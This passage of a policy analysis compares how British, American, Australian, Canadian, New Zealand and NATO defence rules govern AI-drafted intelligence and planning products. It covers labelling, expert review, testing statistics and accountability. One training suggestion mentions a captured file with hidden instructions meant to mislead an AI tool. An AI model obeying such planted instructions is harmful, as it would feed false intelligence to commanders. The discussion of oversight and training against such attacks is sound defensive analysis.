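In applying the principle of understanding, the ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain how a model reached a particular answer, and relies on testing to show the overall level of risk. This is reasonable for a tool that extracts vehicle counts from thousands of patrol reports. It helps less with a single judgement about an enemy's intentions, because good average performance is weak evidence that the judgement is right.

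### What "must" and "should" mean

In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended good practice, which staff are to apply "as far as possible in the relevant context".

A British headquarters may not yet do everything the directive makes compulsory. The ministry was still developing many of the supporting tools, so its cover note describes the directive as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state". An organisation that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. This leeway is probably unavoidable with a technology that changes so fast.

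The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. V1.1 seems to be the latest public version. AGORA, a database of AI policies, has an entry for *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, and Hogan Lovells still described JSP 936 as the main British framework after the AI Model Arena opened in March 2026. This doesn't prove that the ministry missed its deadline, because a review can end without changes and the ministry also keeps an internal version with references that it removed from the public one. The ministry expects NATO's work on certifying responsible AI to influence later versions.

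### The clauses that affect staff work

| Paragraph | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | "Credibly incorrect outputs" may mislead people into poor decisions | Warning only |
| 40 | A product made with AI states that AI was used | Must |
| 40 | For a high-risk product, the risk owner can get information on how AI was developed, used and assured | Should |
| 42 | When AI gives advice, staff identify other sources and their provenance | Should |
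| 76 | The system has performance targets, and evidence for them that matches the risk of failure | Must |
| 129–130 | Training helps users calibrate their trust | "Critical"; should |
| 180 | Someone monitors the system's performance in use | Must |
| 180 | A subject expert checks output that supports important or risky decisions | Should |

Most of the compulsory duties concern the system. The only compulsory step in the table for an individual report is labelling it. In the Chinese ship case, a specialist in nuclear trade who examined the chatbot's finding would have had a good chance of stopping the error, but under British rules that check would have been recommended, not compulsory.

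Leaving the expert check optional lets a commander act when an expert may not be available, such as at night, and waiting could mean losing the chance to act. A required check could also allow for such cases. The ministry could require it for any product that might lead to the use of force, and let a named commander waive it in writing.

The warning in paragraph 37 comes from a comparison between robots and digital systems. When a robot goes wrong, it often does something that people can see, such as driving into a ditch. A digital system's output is usually information, so its errors can be harder to notice. Paragraph 37 sets no duties for dealing with this, but the next six paragraphs contain several.

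The label in paragraph 40, like any general label, doesn't tell readers which statements came from a model. The recommendation that follows it is more useful. It concerns the risk owner for decisions based on the product, who may be several steps away from the person who wrote it. In the ship case, the risk owner would probably have been the commander responsible for the boarding. If the analyst's headquarters had recorded that a chatbot identified the cargo, the commander could have learned this before any aircraft took off. However, the recommendation only requires the information to be available, and a busy commander may not ask for it.

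Paragraph 42 is about how much influence the AI has on a decision. Suppose a model estimates that the enemy can bridge the river within two days. The planner looks for other sources and finds an engineer's estimate of three days and an AI-written summary that also gives two. The provenance shows that the summary copied the model's earlier answer, so the engineer is the only other source. If the planner finds no other source, the commander knows that the claim depends entirely on the model. However, the paragraph doesn't mention reading the sources, which is a separate step from identifying them.

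### How much evidence matches the risk

Paragraph 76 requires those responsible for a system to demonstrate its performance "to a level of confidence that is commensurate with the risk associated with failure". The ministry gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows how much the risk can change the work. Suppose a tool makes no serious errors in n test summaries, and the testers want 95 percent confidence that its true error rate is below p. They need:

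n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a newsletter, a serious error rate below 2 percent might be good enough, and showing that the tool meets it takes 149 summaries without a serious error. For reports that could lead to force, a risk owner might want a rate below 0.1 percent, which takes 2,995 summaries. At 20 minutes to grade each summary, the first test takes about 50 hours and the second nearly 1,000. Most headquarters could run the first test, but for the second they would need help from a central tester, or they could have people check the output instead of trying to prove that the tool hardly ever fails.

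When AI replaces an existing way of working, the ministry also tells staff to consider the old performance targets. It may be enough to show that the AI is at least as good overall as what it replaces. An AI route planner, for example, should carry no greater risk of failure than when people planned the routes.

This test is sensible where someone has measured how well people do the task. A headquarters can compare a tool's movement times with those its officers produced in past exercises. It would struggle to do the same for mission analysis, because even MA-Bench has no human-written briefs for comparison. Without a human baseline, a risk owner who misjudges how well staff perform could accept a poor tool or reject a good one.

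The evidence also has to stay current, so the ministry requires tests of an AI system's old abilities as well as its new ones after an update. But a headquarters that rents a commercial model may have no control over when the supplier changes it. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that recent reforms have made British defence buying faster without necessarily addressing what is unusual about AI, and recommends contracts that fit the way AI works. An obvious first step would be a clause requiring suppliers to give notice of model changes.

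### Training and the freedom to object

The directive's approach to training fits the evidence on automation bias fairly well. The ministry wants users to understand a system's limits so they can calibrate their trust in different conditions. It calls for training on unusual cases that strain both the people and the AI and force a return to other ways of working. For an intelligence staff, an instructor could use a captured file with hidden instructions, or cut off access to the model halfway through an exercise and have the analysts finish without it.

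Organisations must also train and supervise all staff until they are competent. But when the ministry published the directive, it had no established competency profiles for any AI-specific role. Two headquarters could therefore both report that their analysts were competent, even if one had given them a week of exercises with planted errors and the other an online course.

The directive also requires defence organisations to make people of any rank feel safe discussing possible problems with an AI system. This would protect a captain who says the model keeps confusing two enemy brigades. It is less clear whether it protects one who says the general's plan relies on a bad summary, because that also criticises the general. The ministry doesn't specify how an organisation would show that its people feel safe. An anonymous survey could give some idea, as could a record of how many objections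 junior staff raised and what happened to them.

### Whether the rules cover a chatbot-drafted intelligence report

The ministry ties the directive's scope to existing risk management, and particularly to software it develops or buys for a specific defence need. The directive covers, for example, tools for developing courses of action, planning logistics and allocating tasks. It excludes ordinary search engines and predictive text on phones. It also excludes common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot, but only "where the risk associated with the resulting material is low".

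That condition probably brings most intelligence reports under the rules. A report that a ship is carrying nuclear components is not low-risk, even if an analyst wrote it with the same assistant that colleagues use for meeting notes. On this reading, the rules can cover the same software for some tasks and not others.

This reading can be disputed because the directive is mainly about buying and building systems, and many of its duties make sense only for a project with a budget and a manager. An analyst who opens an office chatbot has no project and can't write a hazard analysis before asking a question. The ministry also says its examples are not definitive and leaves borderline cases to judgement, so another reader could reasonably decide that the directive doesn't cover the chatbot, however the analyst uses it.

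It seems better to judge the exemption by the resulting material, because the ministry made the exemption depend on it. This reading also fits the purpose of the rules, since commanders act on the report and not on the software licence. But it requires someone to notice when the use changes. The directive requires a new review of human control and responsibility when a system's context of use changes, which would help if someone had recorded the original context, but for an office assistant there may be no such record.

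The exemption for search engines leaves a clearer gap. It has no condition about risk, and many search engines now answer questions with AI-written text. An analyst who copied such an answer into a report would have used generative AI through a tool that the ministry exempted from the rules. The ministry was presumably thinking of search engines that return lists of links. Applying the condition for office tools to search engines would close the gap.

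It is also unclear whether AI-assisted products must be labelled when someone uses an exempt tool for low-risk work. The ministry itself has disclosed even limited help from AI. At the end of a 2025 report on responsible AI, it notes that people wrote the text and that AI tools helped with spell checks and summarisation, which people then reviewed.

### Who answers for what

The Ministry of Defence stated in its 2022 AI strategy that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence", and the directive divides responsibility among several people:

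| Who | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| User of an exempt office tool | Responsible use, including security and checking the output |
| Risk owner | Judging whether the evidence is adequate, for as long as the system is in use |
| Senior Responsible Owner, who leads a project | Telling the Responsible AI Senior Officer about medium- and high-risk AI |
| Responsible AI Senior Officer | Making sure the organisation has suitable assurance, roles and culture |
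| The organisation's executive board | An annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that others can audit |

The board's statement goes to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants. For systems within the directive's scope, the ministry states that the operator is not solely responsible for what the AI does. The people in charge must identify who is responsible for each contribution to the result, such as the correctness of the training data. The scope therefore affects who is held responsible as well as the amount of paperwork. If a headquarters treats a chatbot as an exempt office tool, the only duty the directive describes is the user's, and a junior analyst may be held responsible for an error caused by poor training and a missing review.

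Each use of AI also needs a rating for ethical risk, which combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be. The rating determines who can approve the use:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which can delegate the decision |

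This should make senior people look at the most dangerous uses, but it has two weaknesses for staff work. The approval covers a type of use, such as drafting daily intelligence summaries, rather than each summary. One summary in a thousand may lead to an attack, and the people who approve the tool cannot know in advance which one.

The rating also depends on the risk that remains after safeguards, assuming that they work as intended. Suppose a tool gets 2 percent of its important claims wrong, and the assessors assume that analysts will catch 90 percent of those errors. Then 0.2 percent of the important claims would still be wrong when they reached the commander. If the analysts actually catch 40 percent, the figure is 1.2 percent, six times as high, and the tool may belong at a higher level of approval. Experiments with doctors and radiologists suggest that such an assumption can easily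 be too optimistic. An organisation could avoid this problem by planting errors and measuring how many its analysts catch before it rates the tool.

The ministry gives special attention to AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, and to novel or contentious uses. It doesn't define how closely a system must be connected to the use of force to qualify. A targeting tool would surely count, but an intelligence summary that somebody later uses to choose a target might not, although it could matter just as much.

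If a British analyst had written the report on the Chinese ship with an approved office chatbot, the analyst would have had to check the output and, on the stricter reading of the scope, state that AI had helped. The commander who ordered the boarding would have owned the risk of that decision. The Responsible AI Senior Officer would have had to explain any lack of training or procedures. But the directive doesn't require anyone other than the analyst to read the manifest, and it makes nobody accountable for the accuracy of the finished report. A headquarters would need its own rule for that, such as having one person sign for each decisive claim.

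### How far the ministry has got

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is the best official account of progress. It summarises the first annual statements from the ministry's Responsible AI Senior Officers. Seventeen organisations had appointed one, from the Army and the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The officers have a leadership role, setting up governance, training and ways to escalate problems. They don't test or certify systems, and they aren't responsible for assuring any particular one.

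The ministry calls its work on responsible AI "formative". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority weren't yet using AI. The need for more suitably qualified and experienced people appeared in every statement, and the ministry calls it the most significant challenge. Officials and suppliers described a similar shortage in interviews for the Alan Turing Institute's *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. The ministry was also still turning its broad policy into practical instructions for particular kinds of AI.

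Some organisations had found it practical to have responsible AI officers at working level, who pass on guidance, report incidents and can take problems to the senior officer. This seems promising for a headquarters, because an analyst is more likely to mention a strange answer from an AI tool to a colleague nearby than to a senior leader in another building.

The report is useful evidence of what structures exist but offers little evidence of whether they work. The organisations assessed themselves, and the ministry summarised the results without giving error rates, numbers of systems or examples of refused uses. Readers can't check its conclusion that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. The admission of a skills shortage is more credible, since the ministry had no reason to invent it. Money is part of the problem. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel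 minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record the warning that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets need to cover training, skills and technical assurance.

The ministry also keeps no central count of the policy documents that people write with AI. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported in November that a freedom of information request had confirmed this, and that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. The finding shows the limit of a rule that only requires a label on each document. If the ministry discovered that a model had been misstating a treaty for six months, it would have no central list of the papers to correct. The finding doesn't cover intelligence reports, however, and a headquarters may well keep better records.

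### Guidance for the people who have to comply

The ministry planned to publish Part 2 of JSP 936, with guidance on how to comply, after developing it during 2024. *Supporting Resources*, a web page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards made with the ministry's research laboratory, describes Part 2 as a toolkit for assessing ethical risk and says it isn't available to the public, though this may change. No public copy seems to have appeared since.

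Part 1 leaves the framework for assessing ethical risk to Part 2, so an outsider can see that a "major" risk needs approval from a body above the organisation, but can't see in detail how an assessor would decide whether a summarising tool is major or moderate. Secrecy seems harder to justify for the scoring method than for examples that reveal what British forces can do. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, lists secrecy, private contractors and weak safeguards among the reasons for concern about human control of British military AI.

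The Defence AI Centre's AI Practitioner's Handbook gives suppliers more help. In *AI and Defence*, the lawyer Tom Whittaker describes it as a step-by-step guide to the ministry's approach. It contains templates for model cards and system cards, and sets out what evidence developers should gather at each stage and whom they should tell about a problem. Its section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

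The handbook should help a company that builds a planning tool for the ministry, and it recommends involving users in testing. Whittaker says its readers are mainly the people who develop, supply and assure AI. An analyst who has an hour to write a report with a finished tool needs something much shorter, such as a page listing which claims to trace and when to call an expert.

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, published in June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements of the directive, JSP 936, and identified eight areas of difficulty, including whether evidence and arguments are adequate. The AI-written summary in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* also lists human–AI interaction and ethics. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive provides a foundation but that the ministry needs better methods, more guidance and more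 capable organisations to apply it.

The study is an interpretation of the text of the rules, so it can show where they are hard to follow but not how often people break them. The difficulty over evidence is easy to believe, because an inexperienced risk owner has no scale for judging it.

### "Be bold": the June 2026 letter and the new taskforce

On 10 June 2026, the Defence Secretary, John Healey, and four other leaders wrote to everyone in defence. Their letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), argues that Britain will lose its military advantage unless it adopts AI faster than its adversaries. It asks staff to "be bold" and "take the initiative", and calls for a move away from "scepticism and occasional use of AI".

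The letter also announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or TF RAID. Two of its four areas of work are staff work. One is combining intelligence from different sources quickly and "with a high degree of assurance", and the other is using AI in planning. (The other two concern the electromagnetic environment and swarms of uncrewed vehicles.)

Much of the letter supports the directive. The leaders encourage all personnel to take AI training within a year, and want every major exercise to include AI and a structured way to record the lessons. Both could help staff judge how far to trust AI. The leaders also plan to work with the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, on ways to quickly evaluate any model for any task. If that succeeds even for a few staff tasks, risk owners will have far more evidence than they do now. Making the newest models available on classified networks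 should also give staff less reason to use unapproved tools, because they will have good approved ones.

The directive is compatible with adopting AI quickly, since teams can often move faster when they know what evidence they need. The ministry wrote in 2024 that it had to embrace AI "at pace", and reported a year later that the rules had given development teams more confidence to proceed.

The letter and the directive encourage different daily behaviour. In the letter, the leaders promise to add AI objectives for civil servants and to reward experiments, rapid prototypes and "evidence-based improvement", but they offer no specific reward for finding an error or deciding not to use a result. The scepticism they dislike is presumably a general reluctance to use AI, not doubt about a particular answer. But a junior analyst who reads the letter may not make that distinction, especially if a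 manager counts how often the analyst uses the tools. The leaders could avoid the confusion by recognising someone who catches a serious AI error as much as someone who builds a new tool.

More AI use also means more output to check. Suppose a headquarters has four experts who can each check five high-risk products a day, enough to cover the 20 its staff now writes. If AI triples that output to 60, the experts can check only a third of it. The expert check is worded as a "should", so a headquarters that falls behind can drop it without breaking a compulsory rule. Every organisation has already reported needing more qualified people, so this is probably the most immediate conflict between the two documents.

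According to the UK government's announcement, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, the taskforce reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff and has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". The announcement describes the same intelligence work as the letter but omits the phrase about a high degree of assurance. The Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, did promise to deliver the technology "safely, quickly, and responsibly".

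The announcement gives no sign that the taskforce can ignore JSP 936, which applies to all the ministry's staff. But major risks under the directive go to bodies such as the Investment Approvals Committee, and an exemption from standard controls could remove that step. If it does, another senior authority would have to judge those risks. The Chief of the Defence Staff could do this, but he would be judging the safety of a project whose speed he is also responsible for.

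The work is already moving towards the front line. In December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced a contract for the British company Arondite to help the ministry run AI across its systems, as part of the taskforce's work. Arondite already works with the Royal Navy's Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade. By then Healey had become Chancellor and Wes Streeting had replaced him as Defence Secretary, so different ministers may have to carry out the letter's promises. One of these is a legal and ethical framework for AI. The ministry could use it to state whether the taskforce's exemptions affect JSP 936 and to require an expert to check reports that could lead to the use of force.

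## Rules in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and NATO

Britain has one public directive, JSP 936, for its whole defence ministry. Its allies rely more on separate memoranda, short staff guides and statements of principle, and they keep some of the most relevant documents internal. This section compares which uses the rules cover, whether staff must disclose that they used AI, who must check the output, what testing the tools need, and who is responsible for errors.

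### The US Army's guidance of 2024

The US Army issued its *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* to its commands in June 2024, about eighteen months before the GenAI.mil portal opened. The guidance covers both developing tools and using them in a headquarters. Under it, users should "distrust and verify" everything a model produces before they use it, and label any document that a model helped to create. Developers should test tools in a controlled environment, allowing for the same prompt sometimes producing different answers.

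Users are responsible for the products and decisions they make with a tool's help, but not automatically for the tool's output. This is a sensible division. In the river case, nobody would blame the analyst because a model's output included a nonexistent second bridge, but the analyst would be responsible for putting it in the summary.

The guidance's main weakness is that it doesn't define verification, so an analyst who rereads a draft and finds it convincing could honestly claim to have verified it. It also recommends verification and labeling but requires neither. The Army planned to review the guidance every year. It was written before nearly everyone in the department had a chatbot, so it is now most useful as a record of the Army's thinking at that time.

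### Strict rules for press releases

The most detailed published American rules for AI-written text are probably those for public affairs, the military's work with the press and the public. They are in Department of Defense Instruction 5400.19, *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which took effect in July 2025.

Staff must publish a notice when generative AI creates content that is central to a public product. If AI has only edited the text, a notice is usually recommended, but it is compulsory if readers might otherwise misunderstand the information or if the text appears under someone's name. The notice gives the purpose or extent of the AI's use and confirms that people reviewed the result. Staff record the same details in the file's metadata and must be able to identify the parts AI created if asked.

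Before a unit uses a model to write public information, it needs a plan that covers who will review the output. The suggested checks are whether the text attributes each statement correctly, whether the sources are authoritative, and whether newer information has shown the text to be wrong or out of date. Checking for newer information would also be a good rule for target lists. The unit must also test the tool before using it, monitor it during use, and retest it if it stops working as expected.

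The instruction excludes every use of AI outside public affairs. If an officer used the same model to draft a news release about an exercise and an intelligence summary about the bridging company, the instruction would require a reviewer and a notice for the release but neither for the summary. Intelligence analysts have their own rules, such as Directive 203, but these rules deal mainly with sources and the wording of judgements.

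The department says it takes this extra care to protect its credibility with the public. Unlike a newspaper reader, a commander can in principle ask which sentences a model wrote, but will ask only if something suggests that a model was involved. The report on the Chinese ship looked like any other report.

Even the public affairs notice can be as vague as a general label. Its sample wording refers to "elements of AI-generated content" without identifying them, so readers who want to check them have to contact the department.

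### GenAI.mil and the January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil in a memorandum on 9 December 2025. Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that staff could use it for tasks such as writing documents and doing research, and could enter controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The platform launched with a version of Google's Gemini. The department later added ChatGPT and Grok, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

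The Department of War offered free training to all employees and called the tools "secure for operational use", a phrase that refers to their security certification, not their accuracy. In May 2026 the department signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. A model on those networks could use far more of the material that intelligence staffs work with.

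The department's AI strategy followed a month after the launch, in a memorandum dated 9 January and headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), it was one of three coordinated memoranda, which Hegseth followed with a speech on 12 January. The strategy includes programmes for intelligence work and operational planning, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*.

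The strategy set new timelines for AI development and called for measures of how new tools affect the mission, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The strategy also directed the department to use models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses, and made objectivity a main criterion for buying them.

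None of these changes gives an analyst a new way to check a summary. Measuring a tool's effect on the mission could help if the measures included errors as well as speed. The strategy didn't replace the department's 2020 ethical principles.

Staff now use generative AI for documents that no public rule on disclosure clearly covers. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, cited AI-generated reports to Congress as a key example of AI adoption, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). Instruction 5400.19 probably doesn't require a notice on these reports because they aren't press releases, though members of Congress might want one as much as newspaper readers would.

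### Whether the United States has a common standard

After the Chinese ship case, officials told Lillis and Cohen that the US government had no single standard for verifying AI output. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that parts of the government use different systems, with different rules and safety standards. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* quotes the department's reply, from an unnamed official, that it "remains committed to the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

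Both statements could be true, since each command may check its intelligence carefully in its own way. But the official didn't describe a procedure or name a rule, and declined to discuss specific reports, so the official's statement is weak evidence of a common standard.

CNN's sources were anonymous too, and they may not know every rule. A memorandum issued by the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer on 12 July 2024, "Guidelines and Guardrails to Inform Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence", could help to settle the question. Instruction 5400.19 directs public affairs staff to follow it, but according to a footnote, only authorised personnel can obtain a copy, by written request. The memorandum may contain a checking procedure for all staff work. If it does, officials familiar with military AI apparently hadn't heard of the procedure two years later,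 which would itself be a problem.

GAO's findings are closer to the sources' account than to the department's. The department writes its guidance on responsible AI centrally and leaves each service or agency to carry it out. The guidance includes six tenets from 2021, which encourage testing and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets are a memo, "not a department instruction".

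GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four said the requirements for their projects weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment. Most had at least begun to apply the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

The central office was also understaffed. As of February 2026 it had filled three of its ten posts for responsible AI, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council where services discuss such problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including writing guidance on generative AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO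 Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, a working council could resolve problems such as uneven interpretation of the guidance.

The department agreed to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing problem. Its officials had earlier told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation, so the staffing problem may take some time to fix.

The ten projects GAO surveyed are a small sample of the 378 AI uses that the department had counted by February 2026, and they include automatic target recognition as well as tools for staff work. The survey covered how teams build and manage systems, not how carefully analysts check reports. It is good evidence that central control is weak, but it doesn't show how many false reports get through. GAO noted in an earlier review that the department is exempt from the public AI inventory that other federal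 agencies publish, so outsiders can't easily study the other uses.

CNN's sources seem more credible on whether a common standard exists. American intelligence analysts share rules for citing AI and describing their sources, but there seems to be no common procedure for verifying a model's statement before someone acts on it.

### The 2024 framework and the defence authorisation act

The White House's October 2024 framework for AI in national security barred agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers that it was.

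It is unclear how much of the framework remains in force. President Trump changed the direction of federal AI policy in January 2025 with Executive Order 14179. Instruction 5400.19, from six months later, cites that order but not the framework. The omission is only weak evidence that the framework no longer fully applies, since a rule about press releases might have had no reason to cite it.

Even if the warning requirement had been fully in force, readers of the ship report might not have seen a warning. An analyst who asked the question, chose some of the material and sent out the result could argue that the report didn't rest "solely" on AI. A rule requiring a warning for any important claim from a model that no person had checked would be harder to avoid.

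Congress has concentrated on how the department manages AI. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* describes the House and Senate committee versions of the defence authorisation act for 2026. Both would require the department to develop governance frameworks and set up teams to manage, oversee and assess models. An act's final wording can differ from the committee versions. The provisions would place duties on the department, not on the analyst checking a draft, though an assessment team could give that analyst much better evidence about which tasks a model does well.

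### American rules since September 2026

The strictest new American rule concerns software. An instruction that took effect on 8 September treats AI-generated code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers remain fully accountable for the code, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect security or safety. Teams must also record which models and versions they used.

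A headquarters could apply most of these requirements to intelligence reports. If a team uses AI to write a program that sorts patrol messages, someone has to review the program and record which model wrote it, but the instruction doesn't require either step for an AI-written summary of the same messages. Software is easier to check in one respect, because developers can run it and see whether it works. But recording the model and version would take no more effort for a summary than for a program.

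A second rule, from 20 October, applies the Trump administration's principles for "unbiased AI" to contracts. One of these principles is that models should prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* explains that buyers can ask suppliers for documents about their models and a way to report bad output. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice. This may improve the next version of a model, but it is too slow to help a commander who doubts a report.

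The rule may also not cover the systems that intelligence staffs use most. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) notes that the White House memorandum behind the rule doesn't apply to national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. Press coverage doesn't establish how the Pentagon's guidance treats them.

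### Australia

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* is dated 2025 but appeared in March 2026. It applies to every kind of AI, including the newest general-purpose models, and to support work as well as fighting. It also covers the Defence Intelligence Organisation, while the Australian Signals Directorate, which collects signals intelligence, follows its own framework. The department is investigating uses such as making sense of large volumes of data for tactical and strategic decisions, so the policy clearly covers advice and planning. It does not exempt office tools, which avoids the British argument over whether chatbots are covered.

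The policy requires that the relationship between a tool's inputs and outputs be "traceable", but it doesn't require a label on documents that AI helped to write. On a strict reading, no large language model could comply, because nobody can follow exactly how the words of a prompt produced an answer. A more practical reading is that the tool must save the prompt and documents and link each statement to its source. Readers with access to that record would learn more from it than from a label.

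The Australian policy also requires AI to perform reliably "against well-defined use cases", with provision for failure. A general chatbot has no well-defined use case until someone defines one, so a headquarters applying this clause would list the tasks its staff may give the chatbot and test it on those. The policy calls for robust testing and for reviews after incidents, in proportion to the possible consequences. Like the British ministry, the Australian department gives no error rates.

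Each system has an Accountable Officer, who decides how people will control it and ensures users have enough training for the risk. The policy does not specify who reads an individual summary or plan before it goes to a commander.

Responsibility can't pass to a machine. All officials answer for their own contributions, and staff must document any transfer of responsibility from one Accountable Officer to another. But the department's examples of Accountable Officers, such as capability managers and design authorities, look after systems rather than reports. If a model's error sent the reserve to the wrong river, it would be fairly easy to find out who was responsible for the tool but harder to find out who was responsible for the sentence containing the error, unless the headquarters had recorded who checked it.

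An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, argues that the policy sets out principles but no operational standard for AI-based target recommendations. The same gap exists in planning. For example, the policy doesn't specify when a model's estimate of a river crossing needs support from a second source.

### Canada

Canada's public guidance for staff is simpler. The Department of National Defence's *Artificial Intelligence at your fingertips* (2025) names Microsoft's Copilot as the approved tool and limits it to unclassified data. Staff may use it to draft reports, summarize long documents and prepare briefing material. They must review everything it generates for accuracy and security, and an expert must review translations.

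The guidance also states that AI "cannot verify critical military intelligence or operational details" and that this work needs human expertise. Having a human make the final check is sound, but the claim about AI is too broad, because a model can still compare a summary with its source. Staff who took the claim literally might skip that useful first check.

Another warning is that AI "will always provide an answer". Models can decline to answer, but it is safer not to rely on them to do so when they lack the information. The list of permitted uses is less cautious about maps, which it allows AI to make. Models had trouble with geography in the US Army's tests, so an officer should check a generated map against a real one before anyone plans a route with it.

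The public guidance doesn't set out any testing, identify who is responsible for errors or instruct staff to disclose their use of AI. A related poster, the Canadian Department of National Defence's *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in the DND/CAF* (2025), refers staff to an internal guideline on generative AI, which may cover some of these points.

### New Zealand

The New Zealand Defence Force (2025) released its staff guidance on AI in response to an information request. Under the guidance, Copilot Chat, the free version of Microsoft's assistant, is the only AI tool approved for all personnel. They can use it with information up to RESTRICTED, a fairly low level of secrecy. A person must check its output before anyone shares it or puts it in a document, and staff must declare its use in documentation and briefings.

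Staff may also move findings from Copilot Chat to systems that hold secret information. They must still check and declare them, and doing so matters more after the move. For example, an analyst might ask Copilot Chat what sort of bridge a certain truck carries, get a wrong answer from the web and copy it into a secret assessment. Readers of the assessment may trust the answer more than they would trust a web page, unless the declaration shows which sentence came from the chatbot.

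The force assessed the tool in May 2025, mainly for security risks. It identified data breaches, unauthorised access and accidental disclosure as possible events, but not false statements. The reviewers rated the risk low to moderate and asked for clearer governance as soon as possible. They acknowledged relying largely on information that Microsoft had published about its own product. That information may be adequate for learning where Microsoft stores data, but it is a poor substitute for testing how often the tool makes errors in military summaries.

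New Zealand's separate civilian Ministry of Defence had stricter rules. Its April 2025 guidance, included in *Response to Your Official Information Act Request* (2025), required staff to get a Deputy Secretary's approval and do reasonable fact-checking before they used AI-generated information in their work. They also had to label such information and make its source clear when it formed the basis of a decision, including when dealing with other organisations.

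Approval at that level is a strong control for a few trials, but it would soon delay work if hundreds of people used a chatbot every day. In October 2025 the ministry was already updating its guidance because Copilot Chat had become available. The labelling rule would be worth keeping, since it takes little effort and helps people outside the ministry.

### NATO and reports shared between allies

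NATO adopted its principles of responsible use for AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. The passage quoted in The Cove calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and testing within defined uses throughout a system's life. The principles are commitments for member states and NATO bodies, and they don't specify which parts of an AI-generated text an analyst should check.

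NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work in 2023 on a certification standard to make the principles more practical. No finished version seems to be public. The British ministry expected this work to influence its own rules, so a delay could affect national policies.

A common certificate would let one ally use another's test results instead of repeating the tests. It would have to specify the tasks and languages the tests covered.

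Allies already share intelligence written under different rules. Suppose a New Zealand analyst declares that a chatbot drafted one line of a summary, and an Australian officer copies the line into a combined assessment without a label, which Australia's policy doesn't require. A British planner who receives the assessment may not know that AI was involved, and would then be unable to follow the British rule to label AI-assisted products.

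Labels can disappear even if every ally has a rule. If each headquarters keeps a label with probability r, the chance that it survives k transfers is:

P(label survives) = rᵏ

If the label has a 90 percent chance of surviving each transfer, it has a 73 percent chance of surviving three transfers and a 59 percent chance of surviving five. This is a good reason for the software to attach the label to the statement itself, so that anyone who copies the text also copies the label.

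Two allies may also appear to confirm each other when they use similar models. Canada and New Zealand both approve versions of Copilot, which the New Zealand ministry's guidance describes as using OpenAI's GPT-4. GenAI.mil includes OpenAI's ChatGPT. Because models tend to share errors, a combined headquarters shouldn't count matching answers from these tools as independent assessments.

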